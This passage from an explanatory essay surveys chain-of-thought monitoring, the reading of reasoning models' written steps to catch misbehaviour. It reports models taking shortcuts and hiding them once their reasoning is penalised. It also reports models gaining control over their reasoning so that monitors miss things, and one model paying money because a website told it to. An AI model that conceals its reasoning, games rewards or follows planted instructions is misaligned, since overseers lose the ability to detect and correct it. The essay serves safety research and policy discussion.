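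A researcher who leaves Claude after repeated refusals is judging Claude fairly. Spillover would mean also avoiding other filtered models without trying them, and these complaints contain little evidence of that. InternetUA's security professionals mostly wanted more reliable access to the leading models, and Crowdfense still used those models to study how existing programs work.

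## Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Content filters check users' requests and chatbots' answers. Developers can also read the notes that many models write before they answer, which sometimes include an explicit plan to cheat. Researchers published the weaknesses of this safeguard early. In July 2025, 41 researchers, many from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called it useful but fragile. By September 2026, OpenAI reported that it could rely on the method less and less.

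### What the notes can reveal

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer or takes an action such as running a program. Developers train it mostly by rewarding correct results, whatever steps led to them. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out that the steps can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answers, including an intention to misbehave.

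A monitor, usually another language model, reads the reasoning steps and flags suspicious ones so that software can block the action or a person can investigate. In one example from the paper, a model wrote that it was transferring money "because the website instructed me to". Someone who saw only the model's actions might have taken the transfer for an ordinary payment.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, on programming tasks. They found that monitoring o3-mini's written reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A company may therefore be able to supervise a new model with an older one it understands better.

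On hard tasks, the model also needs the written steps as working memory. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Results from a later layer can return to an earlier one only through the text the model has already written. If a model has *L* layers and writes *n* tokens of reasoning, then

longest chain of dependent steps ≈ *L* × (*n* + 1).

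A transformer with 100 layers can carry out at most about 100 steps in sequence without written reasoning, but about 50,000 if it writes 500 tokens of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer has to write down part of its work on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can normally understand what it writes.

The written steps are still an incomplete record. A model can do easier work inside its layers, so the text may look harmless even when the computation behind the action was not. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning. A suspicious passage is therefore much stronger evidence of danger than a clean transcript is of safety. Korbak and colleagues warned against drawing a "false sense of safety" from monitoring.

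### What the paper asked for and what companies did

The position paper listed several developments that could make reasoning unreadable. Heavier training on results alone might make the text drift from ordinary English. Developers might also train the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, which would make it a less faithful record. New designs might let models do long calculations without writing anything.

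The paper asked developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. It did not ask them to keep reasoning readable regardless of the consequences. A company might reasonably train the reasoning directly, for instance, if that made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor. The researchers recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety work.

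Before the paper appeared, OpenAI had already hidden the written reasoning of o1-preview, its first model of this kind, from users. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company did this mainly because it might have felt obliged to train the model to write more presentable steps if customers could read them all. In March 2026 OpenAI repeated its commitment not to train the reasoning of its leading models directly, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

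Companies also began to publish measurements. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing the subject in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The following month OpenAI introduced a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, and in April 2026 it released most of the data, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) announced in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The paper behind the tests, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by the formula

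score = share of bad cases caught × share of good cases cleared.

A monitor scores zero if it flags everything or nothing. But one that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones scores 0.89 no matter how common bad cases are, so a company can't tell from a high score how many false alarms its staff will have to review.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed a check that takes fewer resources, in which a language model rates whether a reader could follow the reasoning and whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under the EU's code of practice, some of the reporting the paper requested now goes to a regulator, the AI Office.

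### Accidental penalties

In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally broken the rule against training a model's written reasoning. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

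A monitor that relied only on the reasoning would have missed at least one shortcut in nine without the penalty and more than one in three with it. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the penalty had solved most of the problem. The result comes from one training run, so the size of the effect may differ in other models, but the 2025 paper, which Dragan co-wrote, had led people to expect an effect in this direction.

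Google's competitors have made similar mistakes. Anthropic accidentally trained on its models' reasoning, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI did too, and concluded after an investigation that the training was unlikely to have had substantial effects. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer found most of OpenAI's evidence persuasive and wrote that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. An accidental penalty is therefore not always as damaging as in Google's run, and a company that detects one can go back to an earlier version of the model.

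### Why better models are harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what to write in their reasoning. The company saw this as good news, because a model that can't control its written reasoning probably can't disguise it. OpenAI also found that models had less of this control after further training beyond the initial stage.

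When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model had much more control over its reasoning and was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons: models can now do much more without writing anything down, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise.

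In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two properties that make monitoring harder: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it controls what its reasoning contains. Models that predicted ordinary text better (those with lower perplexity) were better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some design changes also improved this ability. Training by reward and training on text written by other models could both increase control. The team calls the two properties imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

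This is a more serious problem than an accidental penalty, because the main purpose of a model's initial training is to predict text better. A company can remove a misplaced penalty without losing anything, but it can't avoid lower perplexity without giving up some of the model's ability. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested unreleased models and found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

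Astra's design may have contributed to the decline. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model can process the same text several times before writing anything, which in effect adds layers. Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's and attributed the decline to other causes. Mowshowitz accepts that Astra makes little use of this technique but doubts that greater ability explains the whole decline. Outsiders can't settle the question without access to the model.

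Researchers may be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a further stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this as

information = uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning − uncertainty after reading it.

If a safe and an unsafe answer are equally likely, reasoning that always reveals which one is coming provides one bit of information, and irrelevant reasoning provides none. The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful because of earlier training, and it improved monitoring in all three. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. But the method trains the reasoning directly, which OpenAI has promised not to do with its leading models. It may also reward text that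 predicts the answer without explaining how the model reached it.

### Are companies using it less?

There is too little evidence to tell whether these setbacks have reduced use of the method. The evidence consists mostly of developers' own statements, and Google's disclosure was less than two months old at the start of December 2026.

Companies appear to be still monitoring models' written reasoning but preparing to depend on it less. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the model's reasoning together with its actions, and Pachocki calls the tool critical. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that developers now commonly use one language model to monitor another's actions, reasoning or both. That finding doesn't show how many developers monitor the reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought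 monitorability*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring reasoning.

If companies rely less on monitoring a model's written reasoning, they may be judging the tool correctly, since their own measurements show that it has become weaker. Spillover would mean that they also lost confidence in other kinds of monitoring, such as programs that examine a model's internal activity, but OpenAI is investing more in those programs.

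Spillover could still occur between companies, because news about one company's models could lead another to abandon a monitor that still worked on its own. When The Information's report appeared, Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability", in which competitors gave up readable reasoning because they wrongly believed that OpenAI had already done so.

### For and against publishing the limits early

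One argument for publishing a safeguard's limits early is that people who expect some failures are less likely to reject the tool after seeing one. Dietvorst's participants expected too much of the statistical model, but the position paper gave its readers little reason to do the same. It also followed Karnofsky's advice to release imperfect practices early and label them as preliminary.

Some critics of OpenAI have responded as this argument predicts. In *Red Alert* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus cited the paper's warnings and agreed that the method is imperfect, but used the paper to argue that OpenAI should not make its models harder to monitor. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another of the paper's authors, said that reading a model's reasoning is the best current tool and that losing it would be "a major tragedy".

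The opposing argument is that a published list of weaknesses gives companies a respectable reason to stop monitoring a model's reasoning. The position paper allowed for this. It suggested that a developer might adopt a design without readable reasoning and record the decision in the system card, and that companies could stop publishing measurements that proved to have no safety value. A company that wanted a faster or cheaper model could follow this advice and still end up with one whose reasoning nobody could monitor.

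In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has already argued that monitoring written reasoning was always too fragile to be a long-term basis for safety, and that companies should not make readable reasoning a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is useful and has no replacement. Achiam's objection does not look like a pretext, since he thought the effort to protect the method was worthwhile and wanted broader ways of understanding models. But a company with a commercial motive could make the same argument.

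Publishing the method's limits also did not prevent heavy reliance on it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warned that the method could not support a strong safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) without significant technical advances. Yet in 2026 Pachocki called it OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Korbak, then at OpenAI, said it had no good substitute.

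So far the first argument has slightly better support, because even most of the people alarmed by Astra wanted to keep reasoning readable. But these people are mainly specialists who already knew the method's limits, and there is no similar safeguard whose makers hid its weaknesses to compare it with. Commercial pressure to use less readable designs may also grow.

By stating in advance how much decline in monitoring it will accept, a company can make it harder to use known weaknesses as an excuse. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Mowshowitz criticised the promise as vague and asked OpenAI to name the limit.
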